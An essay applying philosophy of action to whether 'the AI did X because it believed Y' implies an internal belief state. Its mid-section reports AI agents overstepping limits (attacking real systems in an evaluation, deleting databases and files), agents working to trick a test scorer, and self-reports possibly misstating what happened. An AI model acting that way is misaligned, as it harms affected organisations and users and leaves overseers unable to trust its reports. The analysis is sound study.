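# Explaining AI outputs by beliefs: does "it did X because it believed Y" imply an internal belief state?

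## What is a reason explanation, and who gives them for AI outputs?

A reason explanation explains an action by citing the consideration the agent acted on. "She took an umbrella because rain was coming" is a reason explanation, but "She slipped because the floor was wet" is not, since she did not act on the wetness. People explain each other's actions this way every day, and they have begun to do the same for AI systems. They say, for example, that a system deleted a file or attacked the wrong computer because it believed something was true. An explanation of the form "A did X because A believed that p" is a belief-citing explanation.

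When someone says that a person did X because they believed Y, few listeners ask whether the explanation implies an internal belief state. That question is open for an AI system that runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It matters in practice because at least one AI developer has relied on a belief-citing explanation to decide whether its model or the people who set up the model's task were at fault for a harmful action.

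### Three questions about reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason that someone may be asking for when they ask for the reason for an action. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which the agent acted, whether or not it was a good one. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the action happened.

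One consideration can answer more than one of these questions. Suppose a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may favour introducing it and may also motivate her to do so. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In that case, her motivating reason is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it.

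Shakespeare's Othello is the harder case. Iago persuades Othello that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Even if infidelity could ever favour a murder, Desdemona was faithful, so Othello has no normative reason of that kind. Her supposed infidelity still moves him, and the fact that he believes she has been unfaithful explains why he kills her.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Othello deliberates about what Desdemona has or hasn't done, rather than about his own beliefs. This counts against psychologism, the view that motivating reasons are mental states of the agent, which dominated the theory of action for decades but is now a minority position. People tend to mention the belief when they explain someone else's action. An onlooker who knows that Desdemona is faithful can hardly say that Othello killed her because she was unfaithful, so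 the onlooker says he killed her because he believed she was. Philosophers call cases like this, where the agent acts on a false belief, error cases. Most of the AI incidents that people explain by citing a belief are also error cases.

### A deleted file

An invented example carries the distinction over to AI. A developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to tidy up a software project. The agent searches the project for any mention of a file called rates.csv, finds none, and deletes the file. But a scheduled job on another server reads rates.csv every night, and that night the job fails. People could explain the deletion in several ways:

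- A bare explanation, with no mention of belief: "The agent deleted the file because nothing used it."
- A belief-citing explanation: "The agent deleted the file because it believed that nothing used it."
- The agent's own stated reason, in its message to the developer: "I deleted rates.csv because nothing uses it."

Like Desdemona's supposed infidelity in *Othello*, the supposed fact that nothing used the file is false. Anyone who knows about the nightly job will therefore prefer the belief-citing version, that the agent acted because it believed nothing used the file. The agent's stated reason has the bare form, as people's own reasons usually do, and is about the file. Whoever adds "believed" also makes a claim about the agent that the agent's message did not contain.

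A more cautious explanation is "The agent deleted the file because its search found no mention of it." This is true in the example and attributes no belief to anything, but it is less informative because it leaves out why an empty search result should lead the agent to delete the file rather than ask the developer.

### How a language model produces an action and a reason

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights, typically billions of numbers set during training, determine how it turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. To do this, the model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which vary with the input while the weights stay the same. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next one.

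Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. An agent also has tools. When the model writes a command in an agreed format, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's input.

In the example, the agent writes a search command and the software returns an empty result. The agent may write "no references, safe to remove" in its chain of thought. It then writes the delete command and, later, the message to the developer. The same process generates the reasoning, the action and the stated reason, but nothing guarantees that they agree. The line in the chain of thought may have influenced the deletion, or the model might have written the same command without it.

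This description doesn't include beliefs, but that is little evidence that the AI has none, because a description of a human brain in terms of firing neurons doesn't include them either.

### Who gives these explanations

Explanations of AI outputs that cite beliefs come from two practices, which use different evidence. An analyst may attribute a belief to the system based on its behaviour, its activations or anything else available, or someone may repeat the model's stated reason. Both practices can produce the same wording, so a reader often cannot tell which one was used.

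Incident reports contain the clearest cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic attributed the attacks to a "false belief" that everything within reach was part of the exercise. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the setup had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. A day later, Fortune (2026) stated the explanation as its own, describing Claude as "believing it was still operating inside the simulation".

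Six weeks after the first report, Anthropic took part of this back. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the July claim to the models' chains of thought, in which Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation. The company now regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The apparent analyst's attribution had largely repeated the model's stated reasons.

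The second investigation used more kinds of evidence. In one test, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious incident, each piece of tool output from that incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic infers that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The comparison is good evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet in isolation. It is weaker evidence about what the model believed at the time, because the fresh copies had not been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

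Some psychological descriptions in this literature do not give reasons in the philosophers' sense. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes OpenAI's agents as working "to trick the scorer" of a test, which is a goal. The Decoder reported that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wants investigators to establish the "motives" behind such misbehaviour. The Stanford entry counts neither goals nor motives as motivating reasons, because they are not considerations in the light of which an agent acts. Still, an agent with a goal or motive usually has related beliefs. For example, an agent that tries to trick a scorer presumably believes something about how the scorer works.

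System cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a model, show both practices. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calls the model's verbalized reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". If so, readers have some justification for repeating the model's stated reasons, though a text can match later behavior without causing it. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that when Mythos 5 takes reckless or destructive actions, analyses of its internal workings, rather than its words, indicate that it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". This is an analyst's attribution, and it is bold because being aware that an action is transgressive would ordinarily include believing that it is.

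In chat and everyday coding work, people mostly repeat the explanation the AI gives. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the database of the company PocketOS. When the founder, Jer Crane, confronted it, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a test copy of the system. Crane posted the reply online, and Tom's Guide quoted it in a headline, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. The reply was another output, which the model generated after the deletion in response to an angry question.

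Not every confession has the form of a reason explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude, after deleting the professor's syllabus and lecture notes, told him it had done so "through my own carelessness". Carelessness may explain a deletion, but it is not anyone's reason for deleting a file.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case close to the invented one. A coding agent was clearing out an old test copy of a project that contained 614 Windows "junctions", entries that look like ordinary folders but point to another location. The cleanup followed the junctions into the developer's working files and deleted 48,218 of them. TechRadar explained that the AI "did not recognize" the junctions as pointers. This means that the AI lacked a belief, which is a weaker claim than that it held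 a false one, because an agent would fail to recognise the junctions whether it believed they were ordinary folders or had no view about them.

In decision support, a single conversation can mix stated reasons with attributions of belief. For example, a doctor's software might recommend looking at one scan before another and give the reason that the first contains a new shadow. If the doctor tells a colleague that the system "thought the shadow was new", she has turned the stated reason into an attribution of belief, probably without noticing. This is harmless for many purposes, but it matters when the colleague asks whether the system would have ranked the scans differently had the shadow been old, because she can't answer that from the software's statement alone.

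### A belief inside the system, or only true of it

An internal belief state is a state inside the system that has the content p and functions as a belief. For the coding agent, p is that nothing uses rates.csv, so the state has to represent the file as unused. To function as a belief, it has to respond to evidence such as the empty search result, combine with the agent's instructions, and guide what the agent does and writes next.

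This is different from its merely being true that the system believes p. Many things are true of people without there being a matching item inside them. A man's debt can explain why he sold his car, though no examination of his body would reveal it. Some philosophers think of belief in a partly similar way, holding that a system believes p if its behaviour as a whole fits that description, whatever goes on inside.

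Two imaginary versions of the coding agent show the difference. In the single-state agent, the empty search result produces a pattern of activations that represents the file as unused. The delete command, the message to the developer and the failure to make a backup all depend on that pattern, so if an engineer altered it, all three would change. The patchwork agent behaves the same way, but a separate mechanism produces each behaviour. One mechanism issues a delete command in response to a request to tidy up and an empty search result. Another produces the phrase "nothing uses it" in messages about deleted files. No state in the patchwork agent both represents rates.csv as unused and guides these behaviours.

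"It deleted the file because it believed that nothing used it" sounds natural for either agent. Whether it is true of the patchwork agent depends on what believing requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that a psychological theory posits beliefs and desires if and only if it posits *states* that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the generalisations of everyday psychology are largely true of those states. The patchwork agent appears to have no state that qualifies.

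It is hard to tell the two agents apart from their outputs alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets out a framework for testing whether a model's outputs are compatible with an underlying "latent belief state" from which they can be predicted. The test is purely predictive, and the paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that the model has a belief. A patchwork agent whose mechanisms happened to agree with one another would also pass. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to prevent the next deletion, because the single-state agent has one state to find and correct, while the patchwork agent would need a separate repair for each mechanism.

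## What does "it did X because it believed Y" logically imply?

Suppose it is true that the coding agent deleted rates.csv because it believed that nothing used the file. Someone could argue from that sentence alone that the agent contained an internal belief state. With A for the agent, X for the action and p for what the agent believed, the argument runs as follows:

1. A did X because A believed that p.
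2. So A believed that p.
3. To believe that p is to be in an internal state with the content p.
4. So A was in an internal state with the content p.

The step from line 1 to line 2 requires only that "because" is factive, meaning that a "because" sentence is true only if the clause after "because" is true. "The window broke because a baseball hit it" can't be true if no baseball hit the window. Likewise, "the agent deleted the file because it believed that nothing used it" can be true only if the agent believed that nothing used the file. The sentence can be true even if something did use the file, since "believe", unlike "know", is not factive.

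Getting from "A believed that p" to a state inside A (line 3) requires a theory of what believing is, and philosophers disagree about that. The grammar alone doesn't imply an internal state. For example, nobody infers from "He sold his car because he was in debt" that the debt was a state inside him. Representationalists accept line 3, while dispositionalists and interpretationists reject it and can stop at line 2.

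Conversely, if line 3 is true, the patchwork agent did not believe that nothing used the file, because it has no single state behind its deletion and its message, and the explanation that cites this belief is false. Someone who accepts line 3 therefore adopts a stricter condition for saying that a system "believed" something, but doesn't learn anything about the inside of the system by doing so.

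### The route through causation

Another argument for a similar conclusion is that a belief can explain an action only by causing it, and that the cause has to be a state inside the agent. Brewer, in *Mental Causation*, takes for granted that when we say someone acted because she believed something, we are making a causal claim. Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument for this in 1963.

The causal argument assumes less about belief in general. A person could have thousands of beliefs that correspond to no inner state, as long as the beliefs that explain her actions each correspond to one. But the argument requires that the belief itself caused the action, not just that something inside the agent did. One of the patchwork agent's mechanisms caused the delete command, but that mechanism doesn't represent the file as unused.

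### Why "believed" appears when the belief is false

When Y is false, the speaker has little choice but to say "because it believed Y" rather than "because Y". The philosopher Peter Unger, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held in 1975 that it is inconsistent to say that a man's reason was that the store was going to close and then add that it wasn't. "The agent deleted the file because nothing used it, although a nightly job used it" is inconsistent in the same way.

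Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the Ambiguity of 'Belief'*, compares such sentences with Moore's paradox. "I believe that it is raining, although it isn't" sounds very odd, but "She believes that it is raining, although it isn't" is ordinary. "She is giving him the money because he needs it, although he doesn't" sounds wrong even in the third person, and only slightly better in the past tense. Alvarez attributes the difference to the factivity of "because". A speaker who says "because he needs it" has already accepted that he needs it, so the last clause contradicts that. People can say such things ironically, but the irony undermines the reason they appear to give.

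Speakers usually fix this by adding "she believed". They also add it when they don't know whether the belief was true or don't want to take sides on a disputed question. Listeners have learned to hear doubt in the phrase, so "She took a taxi because she believed that there was a public transport strike" suggests that there was no strike, although it doesn't strictly imply this. Philosophers call such a suggestion a conversational implicature. With "knew" instead of "believed", the sentence implies that there was a strike. "Suspected" would indicate that she was unsure, and "deduced" that she reached her conclusion by reasoning.

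When an investigator learns about the nightly job and adds "it believed" to the explanation in an incident report, they are responding to a discovery about a server and may have learned nothing new about the agent.

### What an agent acts on

Psychologism is the view that motivating reasons are mental states. If it is true, anyone who correctly cites an agent's reason has cited a mental state, so the agent had an internal state. Ordinary language seems to support psychologism, because we say things like "Her reason was her belief that he needed the money", and a belief sounds like a mental state.

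Alvarez argues that the phrase "her belief" is ambiguous. It can mean her believing something or what she believes. These are different reasons, since "He believes that it is raining" can be true when "It is raining" is false. In her example, a woman gives her cousin money because he says he needs it for his rent, then finds out that he wanted a plasma television. She has discovered that something false motivated her. But it was true all along that she believed he was in need, so her reason must have been what she believed, that he was in need, rather than her believing it.

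Alvarez accepts that his need could not have moved her unless she believed he had it, but denies that this makes her believing it the reason. Similarly, a shopper can't pay with money unless she has some, but she pays with the money, not with the fact that she has it.

In *Was Sally's reason for running from the bear that she thought it was chasing her?*, Stout makes a similar point about rules. Sally runs because she thinks a bear is chasing her, but the sensible rule for her to follow is to run if a bear is chasing her. If her rule were to run if she *thinks* a bear is chasing her, she would first have to examine her own mind instead of checking for the bear. In unusual cases, the belief itself can be a reason. If Sally is prone to delusions, thinking that a bear is chasing her may be a reason to take her medication, whether or not there is a bear. The coding agent's case is the normal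 one. Its instruction to tidy up the project gives it a reason to delete files that nothing uses, and its beliefs about them are not part of that reason.

Stout also doubts that "Sally's belief" picks out a separate thing. If Sally and a friend both believe that a bear is chasing them, do they have one belief or two? If Sally stops believing it and then starts again, does she have the same belief as before? Our ordinary talk of beliefs doesn't settle such questions. "Sally has a belief that a bear is chasing her" only rewords "Sally believes that a bear is chasing her", so it doesn't show that there is a separate item inside her.

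According to Alvarez, "because she believed that p" gives a psychological explanation of an action. The agent's believing that p explains what she did, but what moved her was p itself, the thing she believed. Alvarez therefore denies that this is strictly a reason explanation, a term she reserves for explanations in which the same thing both moves the agent and explains the action, as in "She left because the concert had finished". When p is false, no reason explanation is available, and the agent acted only on an "apparent reason", which Alvarez does not count as a reason.

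Alvarez thinks that this separation prevents two opposite mistakes. One is assuming that whatever explains the action must also be what moved the agent, which leads to psychologism. The other is assuming that whatever moved the agent must also explain the action, which leads to the strange result that something false can explain something. On her view, when an agent acts on a false belief that p, the explanation is still a truth, namely that the agent believed p.

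Her account therefore fully supports the step from "because A believed that p" to "A believed that p", but not a further step to an internal state. She treats "his believing that p" as referring to the *fact* that he believes it, and notes that some philosophers think such phrases can also refer to mental states. A fact about an agent can explain what the agent did without being a state inside it, as the example of the debt shows. She also leaves open whether every bare explanation is short for one that cites a belief. If so, a writer who avoids the word "believed" and says that an agent deleted a file "because nothing used it" has still attributed a belief to the agent.

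### Can something false explain an action?

Jonathan Dancy accepts the result that Alvarez finds strange. He agrees with her that reasons are not psychological states, and his main argument is that people can act for good reasons. Dancy (2004), in *Two Ways of Explaining Actions*, gives the example of helping someone. A good reason to help a person is that she is in trouble and nobody else is around, not that I believe these things. If I can act for that good reason, then my reason for helping can be that she is in trouble. A defender of psychologism can reply that my mental state need only have the right *content*, that she is in trouble. But the content of a belief is not a mental state, so anyone who makes the content the reason has given up psychologism.

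Dancy disagrees with Alvarez about cases where the agent's belief is false. In *Practical Reality* (2000) he proposes to read "He did it because he believed that p" as "He did it because, as he believed, p". On this reading, "as he believed" is a comment on p that lets the speaker give the man's reason without claiming that p is true. So p itself explains the action, and can do so even when it is false. Dancy says that explanations that give an agent's reasons are unusual in being "non-factive".

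Dancy gave his students the case of Edmund, a skater who keeps to the edge of a frozen pond and, when asked why, says that the ice in the middle is thin. In fact it isn't. Drake (2017), in *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality*, a dissertation that Dancy supervised, argues that discovering this doesn't make us doubt that Edmund's reason was that the ice in the middle was thin. But it also seems right that the reason for which someone acts can explain the action, and that only what is the case can explain anything. A flying baseball can't explain a broken window if there was no baseball. Together, these two claims imply that Edmund's reason can't have been that the ice was thin.

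Drake replies that the argument confuses being an explanation with contributing to one. The explanation of Edmund's skating might be that he acted for the reason that the ice was thin, which is true as a whole even though it contains something false. This reply makes it more plausible that Edmund's reason was something false, but gives less support to Dancy's claim that the falsehood explains the action. Alvarez accepts that we can state the considerations on which an agent acted without endorsing them, but holds that when a consideration is false, the fact that the agent believed it explains the action. That seems the simpler account of the English sentence. Dancy's paraphrase is also awkward, because we would normally take someone who says "The ice was thin, as he believed" to agree that it was thin.

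If Dancy is right, only one of the two arguments for an internal state still works. The agent still has to believe p to act on it. Dancy treats this belief as an enabling condition, which the explanation requires but does not include. Line 2 therefore still holds, and anyone who accepts that believing is being in an internal state can still reach the conclusion. The causal argument fails because the belief no longer explains the action, and a false p can't cause anything.

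### Is the mention of belief a report about the agent?

Collins (1997), in *The Psychological Reality of Reasons*, goes further. Collins rejects the view, common among philosophers, that a driver who says "I am heading to the ferry because the bridge is closed" should, strictly, say "because I believe the bridge is closed". These philosophers argue that the driver's explanation may be correct even if the bridge is open, and that the state of the bridge can affect what he does only through his mind. Collins replies that if the driver withdraws the claim that the bridge is closed, he withdraws his explanation too. Adding "I believe" makes the claim more guarded, but the driver still stands behind it.

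According to Collins, belief statements in this setting don't assert anything about anyone's inner life. He reverses the usual order of translation: wherever a driver correctly cites his belief that the bridge is closed, we must be able to attribute to him the plain explanation, "because the bridge is closed". When an onlooker says "because he believes the bridge is closed", the words "he believes" attribute that claim to the driver without committing the onlooker to it. The onlooker may know that the bridge is open, and doesn't have to assume anything about the driver's inner state.

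According to Moran, Collins's book *The Nature of Mental Things* argues against every theory that identifies believing p with an inner state, including a disposition to behave. Collins's 1997 article suggests why. Suppose that people store representations and retrieve them when they say what they believe. A person could then report having a representation with the content p and leave open whether p is true. But he can't say "I believe the bridge is closed" and leave open whether it is closed, because in saying this he endorses the claim that it is.

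This is a serious difficulty for the idea that "I believe" *reports* a representation, but less clearly for the idea that believing *consists* in having one. Nobody can truthfully say "I am silent" aloud, yet silence is a real state. Likewise, there might be a state that the believer can't describe with detachment but that other people can. An engineer who found a pattern of activations that represented rates.csv as unused could report it while knowing that the file was in use. Collins would have to say that the engineer had found something other than the agent's belief.

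### Giving a reason and explaining an action

In *Reasons and 'because'*, Freitag (2024) accepts that people who give their reasons are normally thinking about the world, not their own minds. He argues that psychologism is still true, because its critics misunderstand what giving a reason is.

Freitag's example is Mary, who says, "I go to London because John is there." After a lecture on neurophysiology, she might also say, "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired." The two sentences have the same grammar, but Freitag thinks Mary is giving an explanation only in the second. If she learns that her XYZ-neurons didn't fire, she still intends to go to London and looks for another explanation of her intention. But if she learns that the man her friend Julie saw in London was John's double, she unpacks her bag instead of looking for another explanation. If she learns only that John has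 a double, she will have some doubt and be less willing to make sacrifices for the journey.

Freitag concludes that Mary expresses an intention to go to London and a belief that John is there, and uses "because" to express that the intention rests on the belief. She isn't asserting a connection between John's whereabouts and her trip. The reason she gives is therefore her belief, even though all her words are about John. Other people can't express Mary's belief for her, so they have to report it by saying "because she believes that John is there".

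The argument is convincing about the difference between Mary's two sentences, but less convincing about what her reason is. When Mary unpacks her statement, she shows that her intention depends on her belief. Alvarez and Dancy both accept this dependence but deny that the belief is her reason. Similarly, a shopper can't pay if she loses her money, but that doesn't show that she pays with her possession of the money rather than the money itself. To conclude that the belief is Mary's reason, Freitag assumes that the reason someone gives is whatever "because" connects to the intention. He calls this assumption natural, but an opponent has little reason to accept it.

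He treats explanations by other people separately. When Marty says, "Mary goes to London because John is there," he does put forward an explanation, and Freitag argues that it can be true even when John's presence is not Mary's reason. Suppose Mary wants to see Joan and doesn't care about John. John, who is in London, has Julie tell Mary that Joan is there without mentioning him. Mary then goes to London because John is there, although she doesn't believe that he is. In a more extreme case, John controls her XYZ-neurons from London and makes her intend to go there, so she has no reason at all. Marty's sentence may suggest that Mary wants to see John, but to state that reason outright, he has to say that she believes John is in London.

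The same is true of software. Suppose a monitoring tool marked rates.csv as stale because nothing used it, and a simple script then deleted every file with that mark. The script deleted the file because nothing used it, and we can say so without supposing that the script believed anything about the file. On Freitag's account, then, an onlooker who says "it did X because Y" is committed to less than one who says "it did X because it believed Y".

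Freitag assumes that a speaker can express a belief without having it, as insincere people do, so an AI system's words "nothing uses it" may express a belief whether or not the system has one. He also treats past-tense explanations as explanations proper, even when people give them about themselves. The coding agent's message, "I deleted rates.csv because nothing uses it", is about a completed action, so on this account it offers an explanation, which is false because the nightly job uses the file. If the agent wrote "no references, safe to remove" before the deletion, it was doing something closer to what Mary does when she gives her reason.

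### The deleted file

Whether a language model can act for reasons at all is a separate dispute. If it can, the four philosophers would understand "The agent deleted rates.csv because it believed that nothing used it" differently:

- For Alvarez, the fact that the agent believed this explains the deletion. The agent had only an apparent reason to delete the file, because the file was in use.
- For Dancy, the agent's reason was that nothing used the file, and this explains the deletion although it is false. The agent had to believe it, but the belief is not what explains the deletion.
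- For Collins, the writer of the sentence leaves the claim that nothing used the file with the agent. The sentence isn't about a stored representation, so finding one would not confirm it.
- For Freitag, the sentence reports the agent's reason, which is a mental state. If the agent had no such state, the explanation is false.

Freitag's reading comes closest to implying an internal belief state, but a mental state in his sense need not be one. We can tell that Mary's intention rests on a belief because it changes when her evidence changes. The patchwork agent could show the same pattern. If the developer mentioned the nightly job in time, one mechanism might hold back the delete command while another changed the message. A dispositionalist could count the agent's readiness to respond in these ways as believing that nothing used the file. A representationalist would not, and we can't tell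 from the meaning of "because" which of them is right.

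## Does believing something require an internal state with that content?

We can't determine from the meaning of "because" whether to accept the premise that to believe p is to be in an internal state with the content p.

The dispute is about whether a believer has to contain a state that represents what it believes. Everyone in the dispute agrees that something inside the agent caused its behaviour, but an internal cause doesn't have to represent anything. A car with a worn tyre pulls to the left because of its physical state, even though no part of the car represents "left".

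### Representationalism

Representationalists say yes. They hold that a system that believes p has an internal state that represents p and plays the right causal role in the system (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*). In the most explicit version, Jerry Fodor held that people think in an inner code, the language of thought. To believe that it is raining is to have an inner sentence that means "it is raining" and to use it as beliefs are used, for example as a premise in reasoning. To hope that it is raining is to use the same sentence differently. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's 2011 estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism.

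Fodor's main argument starts from reasoning. Someone who believes that the bank closes on Sundays, and then realises that today is Sunday, will usually come to believe that the bank is closed. Her first two thoughts cause the third and also logically imply it, which is remarkable because causes generally have no logical connection to their effects. Computers show how a physical process can follow logic. They transform symbols according to their shapes, using rules that programmers choose so that true symbols lead to further true ones. If beliefs are inner sentences, brains could work in the same way. Inner sentences with reusable parts would also explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can think that Paul loves Jerry.

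The main objection to requiring an internal state for each belief is that people have too many beliefs. Daniel Dennett pointed out that most of us believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though we probably hadn't stored a sentence about it before someone raised the matter. Representationalists usually reply that only core beliefs need a stored representation, and that we hold the rest in the sense that we would readily work them out. But Fodor held that when a belief causes something, by entering into reasoning or producing an action, its content must be explicitly represented.

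So even for Fodor, "it believed p" does not always imply an internal state with the content p. The coding agent may "believe" that rates.csv is not a zebra without representing that. But explaining the deletion by the agent's belief that nothing used the file implies that the belief helped cause it, and Fodor requires an internal state with that content when a belief is a cause.

### A chess program that "thinks"

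Dennett's best-known counterexample comes from a 1970s review of Fodor's work. A designer of chess programs criticised a rival's program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who knew this could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from how its parts worked together. For instance, a program that awarded points for every square its pieces attacked would tend to bring its queen out early, because doing so lets the queen attack many squares.

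Fodor's reply, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), separates the rules a machine follows from the data it works on. An adding machine has to represent the numbers it adds, but its makers can wire in the rule for addition without writing it down inside it. Similarly, a chess program can follow a policy of moving the queen early without representing that policy, though it does have to represent the position on the board.

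Fodor seems to be right about this particular case, for a reason that doesn't depend on his theory. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that you have a belief only if you ought to change it when you meet strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. It follows that a system that can't revise a supposed belief doesn't have it. A fixed chess program could lose its queen in a thousand games and still bring it out early in the next one, whereas a player who believed in early queen moves would eventually reconsider.

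Still, the example shows that a psychological description can be informative and support good predictions even when nothing inside the system matches it. A report that an agent "thinks it should delete unused files" may describe such a policy, and an engineer who looked for that thought inside the agent might not find it. "It believed that nothing used rates.csv" describes a belief about one file, which the agent formed after a search returned no results. That belief is closer to the position on the board than to the policy about the queen.

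### Dispositionalism

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described believing that the ice is thin as being ready to say so, to agree when others say so and to draw conclusions from it, but also to skate warily and warn other skaters. On this account, Edmund, who keeps to the edge of the pond, believes that the ice in the middle is thin if he is disposed to do such things. AI Wellbeing quotes Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition, on which a person believes something if, given her needs, desires and circumstances, she is disposed to act "as if" it were so.

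The view easily explains our belief that zebras don't wear overcoats, because we are all disposed to deny that they do. It also explains how people can half believe something. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a man has read that the bridge on his way to work is closed. He would say so if anyone asked, but in the morning he absent-mindedly drives towards it. A representationalist can say that he has stored the information and failed to retrieve it. Schwitzgebel thinks we needn't decide whether the man believes the bridge is closed. The man has some of the dispositions that go with that belief and lacks others, and saying which ones he has and lacks completely describes his state of mind. This approach is attractive for language models, which may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

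The standard objection is that a belief alone doesn't determine any behaviour. If Edmund believed the ice was thin and wanted to fall in, he would head straight for the middle. Robert Stalnaker accepts this and defines belief and desire together. To believe p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if p and your other beliefs were true. To desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about if your beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, but this circularity is harmless as long as behaviour constrains both belief and desire, as a pair of equations can constrain two unknowns. More than one combination of beliefs and desires may still fit the same behaviour.

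Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions count towards belief. AI Wellbeing distinguishes narrow versions, such as Stalnaker's, which include dispositions to act and to enter other mental states, from wide versions, which add dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel's version is wide, so on his view a system that acted and reasoned like a believer but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline case. Under either version, "it believed p" does not imply an internal state with the content p. A dispositionalist who judges belief by behaviour must treat the patchwork agent and the single-state agent alike, because they are disposed to do the same things.

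### Interpretationism

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. She can observe what they do and which sentences they accept, but she has to work out the sentences' meanings and the speakers' beliefs at the same time. She can do so only if she assumes that the speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs.

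Dennett's version is about prediction. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. AI Wellbeing quotes him as saying that any system whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This view explains how people knew so much about one another's beliefs for thousands of years while knowing almost nothing about brains.

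But this view threatens to count far too many things as believers, including thermometers. As Wilder notes in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, a system can be perfectly predictable without believing anything. Dennett answers that attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer fails this test because saying that it believes the room is warm tells us nothing we didn't already know from its design.

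A deeper worry is that beliefs would exist only in the interpreter's mind. Dennett's paper "Real Patterns" (1991) tries to answer it. Suppose an image shows black and white stripes, but some dots have the wrong colour. We could describe it dot by dot, or we could say "stripes", state the spacing and list the exceptions. Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description, and that beliefs are patterns of this sort in behaviour. "It believed that nothing used the file" sums up what the coding agent did, what it wrote and what it failed to back up, and predicts what the agent would have done if the search had found a reference.

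Dennett accepts that two interpretations might fit the same behaviour equally well, each with its own exceptions, and that there would then be no further fact about which was right. This could easily happen with an AI agent. On Goldstein and Levinstein's formulation of interpretationism, a system's beliefs are the views that have to be true for its actions to promote its goals. If the coding agent's goal was to tidy up without breaking anything, deleting rates.csv promoted that goal only if nothing used the file, so the agent believed that nothing did. If its goal was merely a shorter list of files, the deletion promoted that goal either way, and we have no reason to attribute the belief. An interpreter would need more behaviour to choose between these readings, such as whether the agent spares files that its searches show to be in use. She wouldn't need to find an internal state that represents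 the file as unused. If the whole pattern fits, she can say that the patchwork agent also believed nothing used the file.

### Practical realism and commitments

Lynne Rudder Baker agreed that beliefs don't need matching states in the brain, but she thought them as real as anything else. Her *Explaining Attitudes* (1995) defends practical realism, on which whether a person believes p depends on what they would do, say or think in various circumstances. The belief belongs to the whole person rather than to a part of their brain. Baker did not try to describe those circumstances in purely physical or behavioural terms, so her account can mention Edmund's wish to stay dry.

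Baker argues that courts, employers and friends routinely explain people's actions by their beliefs, with great success, and that nobody would withdraw those explanations if neuroscientists failed to find a brain state for each belief. A critic can object that something must make it true that Edmund would warn his friends, and that this can only be his brain. Baker could grant that beliefs require a working brain and still deny that they match its states one by one, just as a car needs a working engine to lead a race, though leading the race isn't a state of the engine.

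Practical realism therefore doesn't support the premise, but it doesn't imply that software can easily have beliefs either. In a 1981 paper, Baker argued that computers can't act because they lack the first-person perspective needed to form an intention.

Robert Brandom's account of belief relies even less on what is inside the head. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he argues that someone who asserts that the bridge is closed takes on a commitment. Others may now rely on her word, and she owes them reasons if they challenge it. To attribute a belief is to attribute a commitment of this kind. We keep score of each other's commitments, and we can attribute one to someone without taking it on ourselves. Collins describes an onlooker doing something similar by saying "he believes the bridge is closed".

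Brandom compares a person who says "That's red" with a parrot that has learned to squawk the same words at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but only the person can tell what follows from the claim, such as that the thing is coloured, and what would count against it. For Brandom, these connections give the claim its content.

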